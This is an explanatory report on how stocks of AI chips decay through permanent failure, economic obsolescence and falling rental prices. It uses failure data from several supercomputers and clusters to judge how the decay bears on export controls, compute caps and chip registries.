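# How Quickly AI Computing Hardware Decays and What That Means for Compute Governance

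## What does it mean for a stock of AI chips to decay?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the specialised chips that supply its computing power, or "compute". The United States already restricts which chips China may buy, and researchers have proposed treaties and registries that would go much further. Chips break, lose value and fall behind newer designs, so these controls can become more or less effective over the years even if the rules stay the same. Which happens depends partly on what "decay" means, and people use the word for several different things.

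### The chips, and why governments watch them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

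A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts an H100 at around 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3×10^22 FLOP in a year of nonstop running. The largest training run on public record, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take one H100 more than 16,000 years. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep a run under about nine months. Finishing Grok 4's training in that time would take some 22,000 H100s at their full rated speed, and more in practice, because chips in a large cluster fall short of that speed. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training runs, longer training for 33% and faster chips for 27%.

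Because AI chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion relies on specification sheets, and real performance can differ, but it is good enough to show scale. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026.

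Objects on this scale are hard to hide, which is much of their appeal to a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out what has become the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and draw tens of megawatts. Officials can count the chips and check their specifications. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Very few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the CNAS think-tank report *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines that the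 factories need. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might hide a data centre underground, and that a satellite picture of a building does not reveal what the chips inside are computing.

Three instruments matter for what follows.

- **Export controls** forbid or license the sale of chips, or of the equipment for making them, to particular countries or buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly, most recently (on the list kept by IAPS's *Compute Policy* team) with a new licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. They act on new deliveries and mostly leave alone what a buyer already owns.
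- **Compute caps** are legal or treaty limits on the size of training runs, on the computing capacity that anyone may hold, or on chip production. A cap is stricter than a training-compute threshold like the one in the EU AI Act, which imposes duties on the developers of large models and does not forbid the models.
- **Chip registries** are official records of which accelerators exist, who holds them, where they are and when their owners scrap them. A registry restricts nothing by itself, but an inspector who wants to enforce a cap needs something like it.

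### Three clocks on one chip

Public argument about chip lifetimes tends to mix claims that bear on different questions. A typical news report, carried by SpaceDaily in December 2025, states within a few paragraphs that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value in three to four years, fail at 9% a year, and face a successor less than a year after launch. It then cites two critics who put the chips' realistic lifespan at two or three years.

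A chip's physical life ends with a fault that nobody can repair. Engineers measure failures per GPU-year, meaning one accelerator running for one year, so 1,000 chips watched for one year count the same as 250 chips watched for four. On the evidence so far, permanent failure is rare. Operators at one American academic cluster replaced 0.36% of their A100s (Nvidia's flagship of 2020) a year, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investment newsletter.

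A working chip takes up space and power, and at some point a newer one would earn more in its place. This loss of value is called economic obsolescence. Owners may then retire and scrap the chip. Google's cloud retired its P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli points out that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Owners may also move older chips to lighter work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French national supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then gives them lighter work for several more.

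Much of the dispute in the financial press is about another number, the accounting life, which is the period over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its books. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) suggests that real lifespans may be much shorter than companies' accounting lives, and reports Nvidia's reply that buyers use older chips for other work. An accounting life is a forecast, possibly a bad one, and a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

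*When does it drop out of frontier training?* A chip design's frontier lifespan is the time from its release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have been trained on it. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and finds a median lifespan of 3.9 years for Nvidia's V100 and later designs. Because this lifespan starts at the design's release, a chip bought two years later has about half of the median left.

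An AI chip can drop out of frontier training while it still works and earns money. An A100 bought in 2020 is very probably still in working order. Nvidia's finance chief has said that A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The chip can also still earn money. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, and PC Gamer had already reported its co-founder saying that its prices for chips of that generation rose during 2025. Both firms have an interest in old chips looking valuable, though a signed customer contract is better evidence than an executive's remark. But the A100 is no longer used for frontier training. When Epoch AI did its analysis in 2025, the design had gone more than seven months without being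 used to train a frontier model, longer than 95% of the gaps in the historical record, and Epoch AI assumed that it would not return.

Inference, the running of finished models for users, mostly pays for keeping old chips in use. It splits into many small jobs, so a larger number of old chips can often do the work of a few new ones. Analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) make this point and add that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

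The causes differ as well, which may matter more for policy. Heat and hours of use break chips regardless of the market. Economic obsolescence and the end of frontier use happen largely because better chips keep arriving. An owner who cannot buy a replacement has no reason to throw out an A100 that still works. A control that stops new chips from arriving will therefore also slow some of the decay that its supporters might be counting on.

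### The arithmetic of a shrinking stock

The installed base is all the accelerators in working order at a given time, whoever owns them. It follows simple bookkeeping: next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus losses, plus new chips. In symbols,

S(t+1) = S(t) − L(t) + N(t)

where S is the stock, L the losses during the year and N the new chips. If owners lose the same share *a* of the stock every year to failure or scrapping, then L(t) = a × S(t), and *a* is the attrition rate. Now cut off new chips entirely, so that N is zero. After t years the stock is

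S(t) = S(0) × (1 − a)^t

and the time it takes to fall by half is

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − a)

For small rates this is close to 0.69 divided by *a*. A stock that loses 5% a year halves in about thirteen and a half years.

Everything then hangs on the rate, and the rates in circulation differ by a factor of more than eighty.

| Annual rate | Where the figure comes from | Half-life | Left after five years |
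|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100 replacements at one academic cluster | 192 years | 98% |
| 9% | The failure rate often quoted from Meta's training of Llama 3 | 7.3 years | 62% |
| 30% | Depreciation of compute in *GATE* | 1.9 years | 17% |

None of these figures is a reliable estimate of attrition. The 192 years is not a forecast, because the cluster's operators had watched those cards for under two and a half years, the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than young ones, and the figure leaves out scrapping. According to Zeoli, the 9% rests on a misreading, because Meta was counting interruptions to a training job, and a restart fixes most of those. *GATE* deliberately combines physical wear with technological obsolescence in its 30% rate, because it treats compute as an economic asset. Using that rate in the stock equation to estimate how many chips will still exist in five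 years would count many working chips as gone.

The decay described so far is absolute decay, a fall in the chips or computing power that remain. Relative decay is the fall in a fixed stock's share of world computing power as the world total grows, and at present it is very fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world total grows at the same pace, a country that has 10% of it and stops acquiring chips will have 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, even if every chip keeps running. Because of this growth, older chips are such a small part of Epoch AI's sales totals that it does not subtract retired ones.

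The two kinds of decay matter to different people. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about its share of total computing power. Someone who fears a particular danger, such as an AI system that could help design a biological weapon, cares whether enough computing power exists to build such a system. A stock of chips may still be large enough for that even as its share of a fast-growing total shrinks.

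### The puzzle

Judging by the stock equation alone, a control on new chips seems to become more restrictive over time without any change to the rule, because old chips fail, nothing replaces them, and less hardware is left to govern each year.

In *GATE*, better hardware improves only the chips that people buy from then on, while better software improves every chip already installed. This difference works against the control. Software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to Fortune. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields, have a larger effect. Studies that *GATE* draws on find that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has halved every 9 to 16 months. Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour an international halt to frontier AI development, accept in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*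 that a halt may require monitoring more compute over time, as dangerous projects come to need less of it.

Those halving times come from benchmarks, and from years when researchers had ever more chips for testing ideas. Progress might slow under a freeze, and Barnett and Scher list how much it depends on access to compute among their open questions. But a shrinking stock could still support more dangerous projects over time. If a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips today, a frozen stock of 100,000 could support ten such projects at once. Suppose the stock shrinks by 30% a year, the harshest rate in the table, and the project's needs halve every 16 months, the slowest pace in those studies. After four years, about 24,000 chips remain and each project needs 1,250, so the stock could support nineteen.

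## How often do AI chips physically fail?

The frozen stock in the last example shrank by 30% a year. Physical failure alone would shrink it far more slowly, but published estimates vary widely, from fewer than four in a thousand chips failing each year to the claim that a heavily used chip lasts three years at most. If the high estimates were right, a country cut off from new chips would soon have few left, and a regulator could almost just wait for them to fail. Most of the disagreement arises because sources count different events as "failures".

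### From an error to a dead chip

In November 2024, an H100 in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had a memory error too large for its built-in correction to fix. The chip had been running one user's job for almost 23 hours, and the job failed eleven seconds after the error. The chip had to be reset to replace the faulty row of memory cells with a spare, and the machine was taking jobs again about nineteen hours after the error. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) traces the incident through Delta's logs.

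An *error* is a malfunction that the chip or its software records. A *job interruption* is the unplanned end of a computation, whatever the cause. A *repairable fault* keeps a chip out of service until someone restarts it, reseats it or repairs something around it. In a *permanent replacement*, the operator retires the chip and installs another. Only permanent replacements count as physical losses from the stock, so the Delta incident, which involved an error, an interruption and a repairable fault within a day, did not reduce the installed base.

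Errors outnumber chip replacements by orders of magnitude. Over 895 days, Delta's 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four of the chips, or about one for every 3,700 errors. More than half of the errors involved memory management, and a user's buggy code can trigger those by trying to access memory it isn't allowed to use.

Crash counts are also a poor measure of how often chips physically fail. In *Examining Failures and Repairs on Supercomputers with Multi-GPU Compute Nodes*, Taherin, Patel and colleagues (2021) compare two generations of the Japanese supercomputer Tsubame and define a failure as any error that crashes an application. A reboot, a software update or a new part may fix it. They attribute about 94 of the 338 failures on the newer machine, Tsubame-3, to GPU hardware. They attribute about 74 more to bugs in GPU drivers, the software a computer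 uses to operate its GPUs, which don't destroy chips.

Interruptions still matter to whoever runs a cluster, because a large training job needs all its chips at once. Cui and colleagues estimate that each of Delta's GPU machines was available a little over 99% of the time. In their simulation, a month-long job on 608 H100s needed 31 spare chips, about 5% extra, to stay available 99.9% of the time. These spares add to the cost of running a large cluster, but they don't reduce the total stock of working chips.

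Failure rates also depend on age. Engineers usually split a component's life into three phases. Manufacturing flaws and bad assembly cause a burst of early failures. Random failures then occur at a low and fairly steady rate for a long time, until parts begin to wear out and the rate climbs again. Plotted against age, the failure rate looks like the cross-section of a bathtub.

Delta's A100s fit the first part of that curve. A critical error occurred somewhere in the system about every nine minutes during testing and every 1.4 hours in regular service, when the rate showed no clear trend. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same machine, shows how few chips can cause the early errors. One GPU produced 99% of more than 38,000 memory errors of one kind, and continued to produce them for 17 days before anyone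 dealt with it. Six of 848 chips had serious memory faults, mostly during testing, and the paper assumes that staff replaced those chips. The count of four A100 replacements excludes this test phase. A new fleet may therefore lose roughly 0.5 to 1% of its chips once, at the start, on top of any annual rate.

### Memory, links and heat

An AI chip's fast memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, has become a weak point. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of running, compared with about once every 32 years for an A100. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to capacity, since Delta's H100s carry 96 gigabytes each and its A100s carry 40. They suspect that the newer memory's lower signalling voltage and taller stacks, which shed heat less easily, also contribute. Both designs have 512 spare memory rows for repairs, and repairs failed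 eight times on the H100s. Delta's operators replaced two H100s, both with memory faults, and four A100s that had stopped starting up.

Links between chips cause many errors but, on this evidence, few permanent failures. Delta's A100s had 1,922 errors on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in the same machine. A job that encountered one had a 54% chance of failing, but the staff considered most of the errors benign. The H100s had none in 146 days. A GPU can also "fall off the bus", meaning the host computer loses contact with it. The cause is often a loose connection or contacts damaged by repeated heating and cooling, which a technician may be able to fix.

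Heat makes most things worse. The best evidence for that comes from an older machine, Titan, discussed below.

### Where 9% a year comes from

The most quoted failure rate goes back to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which describes training a large language model on 16,384 H100s. 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* repeats the counts. In 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 47 of them planned. Of the 419 unplanned interruptions, Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. The sum that follows is short:

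16,384 chips × 54 / 365 ≈ 2,424 GPU-years

(148 + 72) / 2,424 ≈ 0.091 per GPU-year

A press report cited by TrendForce rounds this rate to 9% a year and multiplies by three to get 27% over three years. Compounding gives about 25%, because each year's failures come only from the chips still working. The coverage's counts and percentage also don't match, since 148 is 35% of 419, not the 30.1% it gives. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual rate falls to about 8%, which makes little difference.

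The larger problem, which Zeoli raised, is that the 220 events were interruptions, and an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip died. Training on this scale spreads one calculation over every chip, and the chips exchange results at each step, so a fault in one stops them all. Meta logged the reason for each stop and restarted the job. Its category of GPU failures even includes failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. The cluster still spent over 90% of its time on effective training, and only three incidents needed significant manual work. That doesn't mean only three chips died, because automatic systems can replace a machine that has a dead chip with a spare. The 220 may also count some chips more than once, since a single bad chip can stop a job several times.

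Delta gives a rough idea of how often such events end with a chip being replaced. Its H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 243 GPU-years, or 9.9 per 100 GPU-years, which is close to Meta's rate of interruptions. The operators replaced two chips. If Meta also lost one chip for every twelve events, its 220 interruptions would amount to about 18 dead H100s, or 0.8% a year. This estimate is uncertain because the ratio rests on two chips in a much less busy machine. It does show how similar hardware can have a "failure rate" of 9% and a loss rate below 1%, so the 9% is best treated as roughly an upper limit on losses.

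### Six replacements at Illinois

Data from Delta, an academic cluster, is valuable because its operators reported replacements at all. Zeoli's newsletter gives annual replacement rates of 0.36% for Delta's A100s and 0.82% for its H100s, and the published version of the Delta paper supports both. It reports four replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days (1,098 GPU-years) and two among 608 H100s over 146 days (243 GPU-years).

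With only six events, both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the annual failure rate is 0.1 to 0.9% for the A100 and 0.1 to 3% for the H100, so the apparent gap between the two designs could easily be chance.

The chips also ran under mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C on average and never above 49°C. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The earlier text gave only 20% for the H100s, with some never used, because the machine was still new. A commercial operator would want to use the chips far more. If failures rose in direct proportion to use, continuous use would raise the two failure rates to about 0.7% and 2%. Proportionality is a guess, though, and some parts fail just from being powered on.

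### Titan and its bad resistor

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran Titan from 2012 to 2019, with 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X GPUs. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, released the service histories of its GPUs, more than 30,000 of them including the replacements. Together these cover over 100,000 GPU-years. (The catalogue entry for the data has 100,000 "hours", evidently a slip, since 18,688 GPUs running for six years make about 112,000 GPU-years.)

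*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 first failures among the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. In 3,093 cases the failure was an uncorrectable memory error, and in 1,127 the host computer lost contact with the GPU. The other 78% did not fail while they were in the record. Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a crude rate of about 4% a year. These failures often led to a replacement, but not always.

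That 4% combines two groups of GPUs with quite different failure rates. The GPU-years include more than 11,000 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed from 2016 on, and too few of those failed for Min and colleagues to model. If the newer GPUs ran for two and a half years on average, the older ones account for about 72,000 GPU-years, and their failure rate was closer to 6%.

A lower figure also cited for Titan, a mean of 2.8 years, cannot be the life expectancy of a GPU. At that average, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 36,000 failures, but the record shows little more than a tenth of that. A mean of about this size could come from averaging only the lifetimes of the GPUs that failed, or from averaging the time each GPU spent in the machine, which is a little over three years. Both methods ignore how much longer the surviving GPUs would have lasted.

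Most of the GPU failures on Titan had one cause. In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues describe a wave of failures that began in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. The manufacturer had used a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit, and the only remedy was to replace the GPU. This happened to idle GPUs as well as busy ones, as long as current reached the resistor. The defect also reduced the useful work Titan could do, because some users split their work into smaller jobs in the hope of avoiding bad GPUs and others reserved a spare machine or two.

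Failures among Titan's older GPUs cluster at about three and a half years of age. A study of their first two and a half years, as long as Cui and colleagues watched Delta's A100s, would have missed most of these failures, so newer data may miss later failures too. Titan also had early failures. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that the new machine completed 92 to 93% of its jobs in a 14-day stress test that required 95%.

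Cooling made a large difference. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air came in from below, so the air was already warm when it reached the top cage. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the Titan study's survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. By his reading, over 90% survived six years in that cage's best positions, and over 60% in its worst. At a constant annual rate, 90% survival over six years means a loss of 1.7% a year, and 60% survival means a loss of 8% a year. Loss rates for GPUs of the same model in the same machine therefore differed almost fivefold by position.

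It is less clear how heavily Titan's GPUs were used. The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer* reports that Oak Ridge put the machine's utilisation at 90%. But Wang and colleagues found that only about a fifth of jobs used the GPUs, although over three quarters of the very largest jobs in 2017 and 2018 did.

Failure data from the Tsubame supercomputers suggest that GPUs have become sturdier since then. Counts in Taherin and colleagues imply about 6 GPU crashes per 100 GPU-years for Tsubame-2, which had the same K20X model as Titan, and about 1.6 for the P100s in Tsubame-3. Some of the improvement came from the operators, who had learned to test more and replace suspect cards early.

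| Fleet | GPU-years | Use | What the count covers | Events per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s, 2022–2025 | 1,098 | 51% | Replacements | 0.36 |
| Delta, 608 H100s, 2024–2025 | 243 | 41% | Replacements | 0.82 |
| Tsubame-3, 2,160 P100s, 2017–2020 | about 6,000 | unpublished | Crashes due to GPU hardware | about 1.6 |
| Titan, over 30,000 K20Xs, 2012–2019 | about 100,000 | 90% for the whole machine | First serious failures, older GPUs only | about 4 |
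| Tsubame-2, 4,224 K20Xs, 2012–2013 | about 6,600 | unpublished | Crashes due to GPU hardware | about 6 |
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 2,424 | over 90% of the time | Interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | 9.1 |

### Newer and larger fleets

The evidence is much thinner for the fleets that matter most to AI policy. *GPU Useful Life*, a set of research notes, summarises a Meta study of its A100 research clusters, which held 24,000 GPUs and ran at over 80% utilisation for eleven months. The study covers about 22,000 GPU-years, twenty times the total for Delta's A100s, under far heavier use. *GPU Useful Life* concludes that individual GPUs seldom fail physically, but that in a fleet of this size some failure happens every day. Losing one GPU a day out of 24,000, for example, would amount to only 1.5% a year.

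Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, ran more than 27,000 of Nvidia's V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever bought a second set. This rules out mass failure but not a moderate failure rate, since a loss of 3% a year would have required only about 800 replacement GPUs annually, which a large stock of spares could have covered. Google's seven- to eight-year-old TPUs show that chips can last that long, but nobody outside Google knows what share of the original chips has survived. Goedecke also cites an anonymous comment on an internet forum about an academic cluster that lost under 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would mean less than 4% a year if the comment is accurate.

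The alarming reports concern Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. *GPU Useful Life* reports a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to be returned to the manufacturer, and classes these as early failures that testing can screen out. The figure is secondhand, and it is a share of chips, not an annual rate. The manufacturer may repair or replace returned chips, so early failures are mostly a nuisance for buyers in good standing. Buyers that export controls have cut off from the manufacturer would have to bear the losses themselves.

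Blackwell also changed the unit that can break, because Nvidia sells the GB200 version as a rack of 72 GPUs that work closely together. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists among its topics the system's unreliability and the downtime caused by its backplane, the panel that connects the chips in a rack. A backplane fault can idle dozens of GPUs without destroying any. Counting all GPUs out of action will therefore give a much higher failure figure for these racks than counting only dead GPUs.

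### "Three years at most"

In late 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that GPUs in data centres might last only one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who added that lighter use would prolong their lives. Goedecke traced the claim to a post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous technology investor. The post quotes the architect on chips under constant heavy use: "I think the lifespan will be three years at most."

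Goedecke thinks the interview came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, and that such work rewards people for sounding confident. The guess about Tegus is reasonable, since similar screenshots in the investor's feed credit the company, but it is unconfirmed. The wording is a stronger reason for caution, because "I think" introduces an estimate, and an architect with access to Google's replacement records could have given a rate.

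Taken literally, the claim also requires an extraordinary failure rate. For only 5% of a fleet to survive three years, 63% of the remaining chips must fail every year. Meta's interruption rate, even if wrongly treated as a permanent failure rate, would leave 75% of chips working after three years. Over 95% of GPUs in Titan's best-cooled cage survived three years, even though Titan had a defective part.

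The architect's remark may be true if it referred to how long Google wants to keep a chip on its most demanding work, or how long a chip's output is worth the electricity it uses. As a claim about physical failure, it is implausible and unproven. It can't be ruled out, because data centres now run their chips hotter and harder than academic machines do, and no public study has followed a heavily used H100 fleet for three years. But policymakers who relied on it would be relying on one anonymous person's opinion, which later coverage has mostly repeated.

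### A range to work with

The evidence suggests that about 0.5 to 5% of AI chips fail physically and permanently each year after the initial tests. The best single guess for chips in heavy use is about 2%.

| Case | Annual loss | Main support | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | Both Delta fleets together | 98% | 95% |
| Middle | 2% | Delta's H100s scaled up to full use; Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 90% | 82% |
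| High | 5% | Titan as a whole, with some allowance for harder use | 77% | 60% |

The middle figure is a judgement based on several weak sources of evidence that fall between 1.5 and 2%, none of which directly measures permanent failures in a modern training cluster. The high case represents widespread problems, such as a faulty component in a widely used design or years of poor cooling. A single batch of chips could exceed it, as Titan's older GPUs probably did at around 6%. A whole country's stock contains several designs from different years, so a defect in one of them would raise the overall failure rate less. Meta's 9% can serve as a stress test, though it counts interruptions rather than permanent failures.

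These rates exclude scrapping, and they come from operators who could buy spares. An owner who couldn't buy them would probably keep using faulty chips for longer and take parts from dead machines. But that owner might also have to leave working chips idle when a power supply or circuit board failed.

The largest gap in the evidence is how often old chips fail. The ten-year column assumes that a chip is no more likely to fail in its ninth year than in its second, and nobody has shown this. Titan's record covers less than seven years and Delta's covers two and a half. Memory failures on Titan came in two waves, which may be a sign that the assumption is wrong. Min and colleagues suspect separate causes for the two waves but have no direct evidence of what they were. If chips begin to wear out at eight or ten years, a frozen stock could hold up well for most of a decade and then shrink quickly.

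Delta's chips were liquid-cooled and held up well, so there is already some evidence on liquid cooling. It isn't yet known how reliable dense racks like the GB200's will be after several years at full load. Their pumps, hoses and backplanes can fail, as well as their chips.

The big cloud companies could settle much of this, because they have run hundreds of thousands of accelerators for years and know how many they have replaced, but they do not publish the figures. Even Taherin and colleagues, who studied a university's supercomputer, left out the effects of temperature and humidity, partly because the information was commercially sensitive. Researchers therefore rely on the data that is public. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026), for example, tested a new method of predicting GPU failures on records from Titan, which Oak Ridge had switched off seven years earlier.

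## How quickly do older chips lose their economic value?

If about 2% of chips break for good each year, nine in ten still work after five years. How long their owners want to run them depends on what the chips earn. The H100's earnings rose in 2026, although many analysts had predicted in 2025 that they would collapse once its successor arrived in volume.

### When it pays to switch a chip off

The owner has already paid for the chip, and switching it off won't bring the money back, so the purchase price drops out of the decision. The owner does best to keep the chip running as long as

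rent per hour × share of hours rented > power, space and upkeep per hour

This is the shutdown rule. For a company that uses its own chips, the "rent" is what the same computation would cost it elsewhere.

Power turns out to be cheap compared with rent. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip. Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data centre assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads. At full load, an H100 then uses

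1.28 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $0.12 of electricity an hour

The costs of space and upkeep are harder to estimate. One estimate, of uncertain origin, is that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run in total, or about $0.50 per hour for each kilowatt the chip and its share of the server draw. That is probably high, since a new data centre in Epoch AI's model costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or only $0.97 per kilowatt per hour, even with the chips included. At $0.50 per kilowatt per hour, an H100 costs about $0.64 an hour to run.

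Neither the H100 nor the A100 is close to being shut down as uneconomic. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, an H100 would cover its running costs even if it stood idle three quarters of the time. The cheapest A100 offer in Thunder Compute's November 2026 price comparison was the company's own, at $1.09 an hour. At that price, an A100 would need to be rented about 37% of the time to cover its running costs.

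A chip can be worth running even if it was a bad investment. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* estimates that installing and maintaining an H100 in a data centre costs $50,000 or more. When one-year contracts reached their low of about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, an owner kept roughly $1.06 of that after running costs, so recovering $50,000 would take more than five years even without interest. The buyer may well regret the purchase, but would lose more by switching the chip off. The dispute over company profits is mostly about whether such purchases pay off, but whether the chip stays on matters more for compute governance.

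### When power is the bottleneck

Many data centres can't get more electricity. There, every kilowatt that an old chip uses is unavailable to a new one, and a chip can cover its running costs and still be in the way. The owner should replace it once

(new chip's rent − its purchase cost per hour) / its kilowatts > old chip's rent / its kilowatts

This replacement rule leaves out power, space and upkeep because they cost about the same per kilowatt for either chip. It includes the price of the new chip because the owner hasn't yet spent that money.

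The rents below come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report citing Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 belongs to the later Blackwell generation. The power figures are Nvidia's ratings for eight-chip servers, divided by eight.

| Chip | Rent per hour, 7 September 2026 | Kilowatts per chip | Rent per kilowatt per hour |
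|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 1.28 | $2.56 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 1.28 | $3.56 |
| B200 | $6.75 | 1.79 | $3.77 |

The B200 earns almost 50% more per kilowatt than the H100, before subtracting the cost of buying it. Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026) gives an American price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, a slightly newer Blackwell chip, or $68,750 per chip. Epoch AI's model counts 24% of a server's price as a cost each year, including interest, which comes to $1.88 an hour per chip, or $1.05 per kilowatt. Subtracting that cost reduces the B200's hourly earnings per kilowatt from $3.77 to $2.72.

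That beats the H100 by 16 cents, a margin that the cost of new network equipment could easily wipe out. An owner who wanted the money back in three years would keep the H100, and these numbers don't justify scrapping an H200 either. The A100 does worse, earning $1.67 per kilowatt at the $1.35 an hour that the data firm Silicon Data recorded in December 2025. An A100 is therefore worth running unless the owner is short of power and can buy something better to replace it.

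### What H100s have rented for

The H100 reached the market in the autumn of 2022, when far more companies wanted AI chips than could get them. In December 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a fairly poor operator, borrowing at 13% interest, could provide an H100 for $1.525 an hour, including the cost of buying the chip. Customers with the best deals paid around $2, and desperate customers paid more than $3. Advertised prices for renting by the hour went above $8.

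Supply then caught up with demand. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history with two useful series. The composite index blends many kinds of rental and gives the big clouds extra weight. The contract series shows the middle half of prices in one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
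| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite index of H100 rental prices fell by about 35% a year, and contract prices fell by about 24% a year. Latent Space, looking mainly at small clusters, reported drops of 40% a year or more. It also noted that Nvidia's marketing had projected a price of $4 an hour for four years. The H100's apparent loss of value therefore ranged from about a quarter to two fifths a year, depending on who was renting. The steepest declines reflect the end of a scarcity premium that few large customers had paid.

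Competition drove much of the fall in prices. Early in 2025, SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market in which many GPU cloud providers competed for mostly the same customers. Amazon's cloud, AWS, cut its GPU prices by up to 44% that summer. AWS attributed the cuts to economies of scale, while the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, thought strong demand for AWS's newer Blackwell machines had also contributed.

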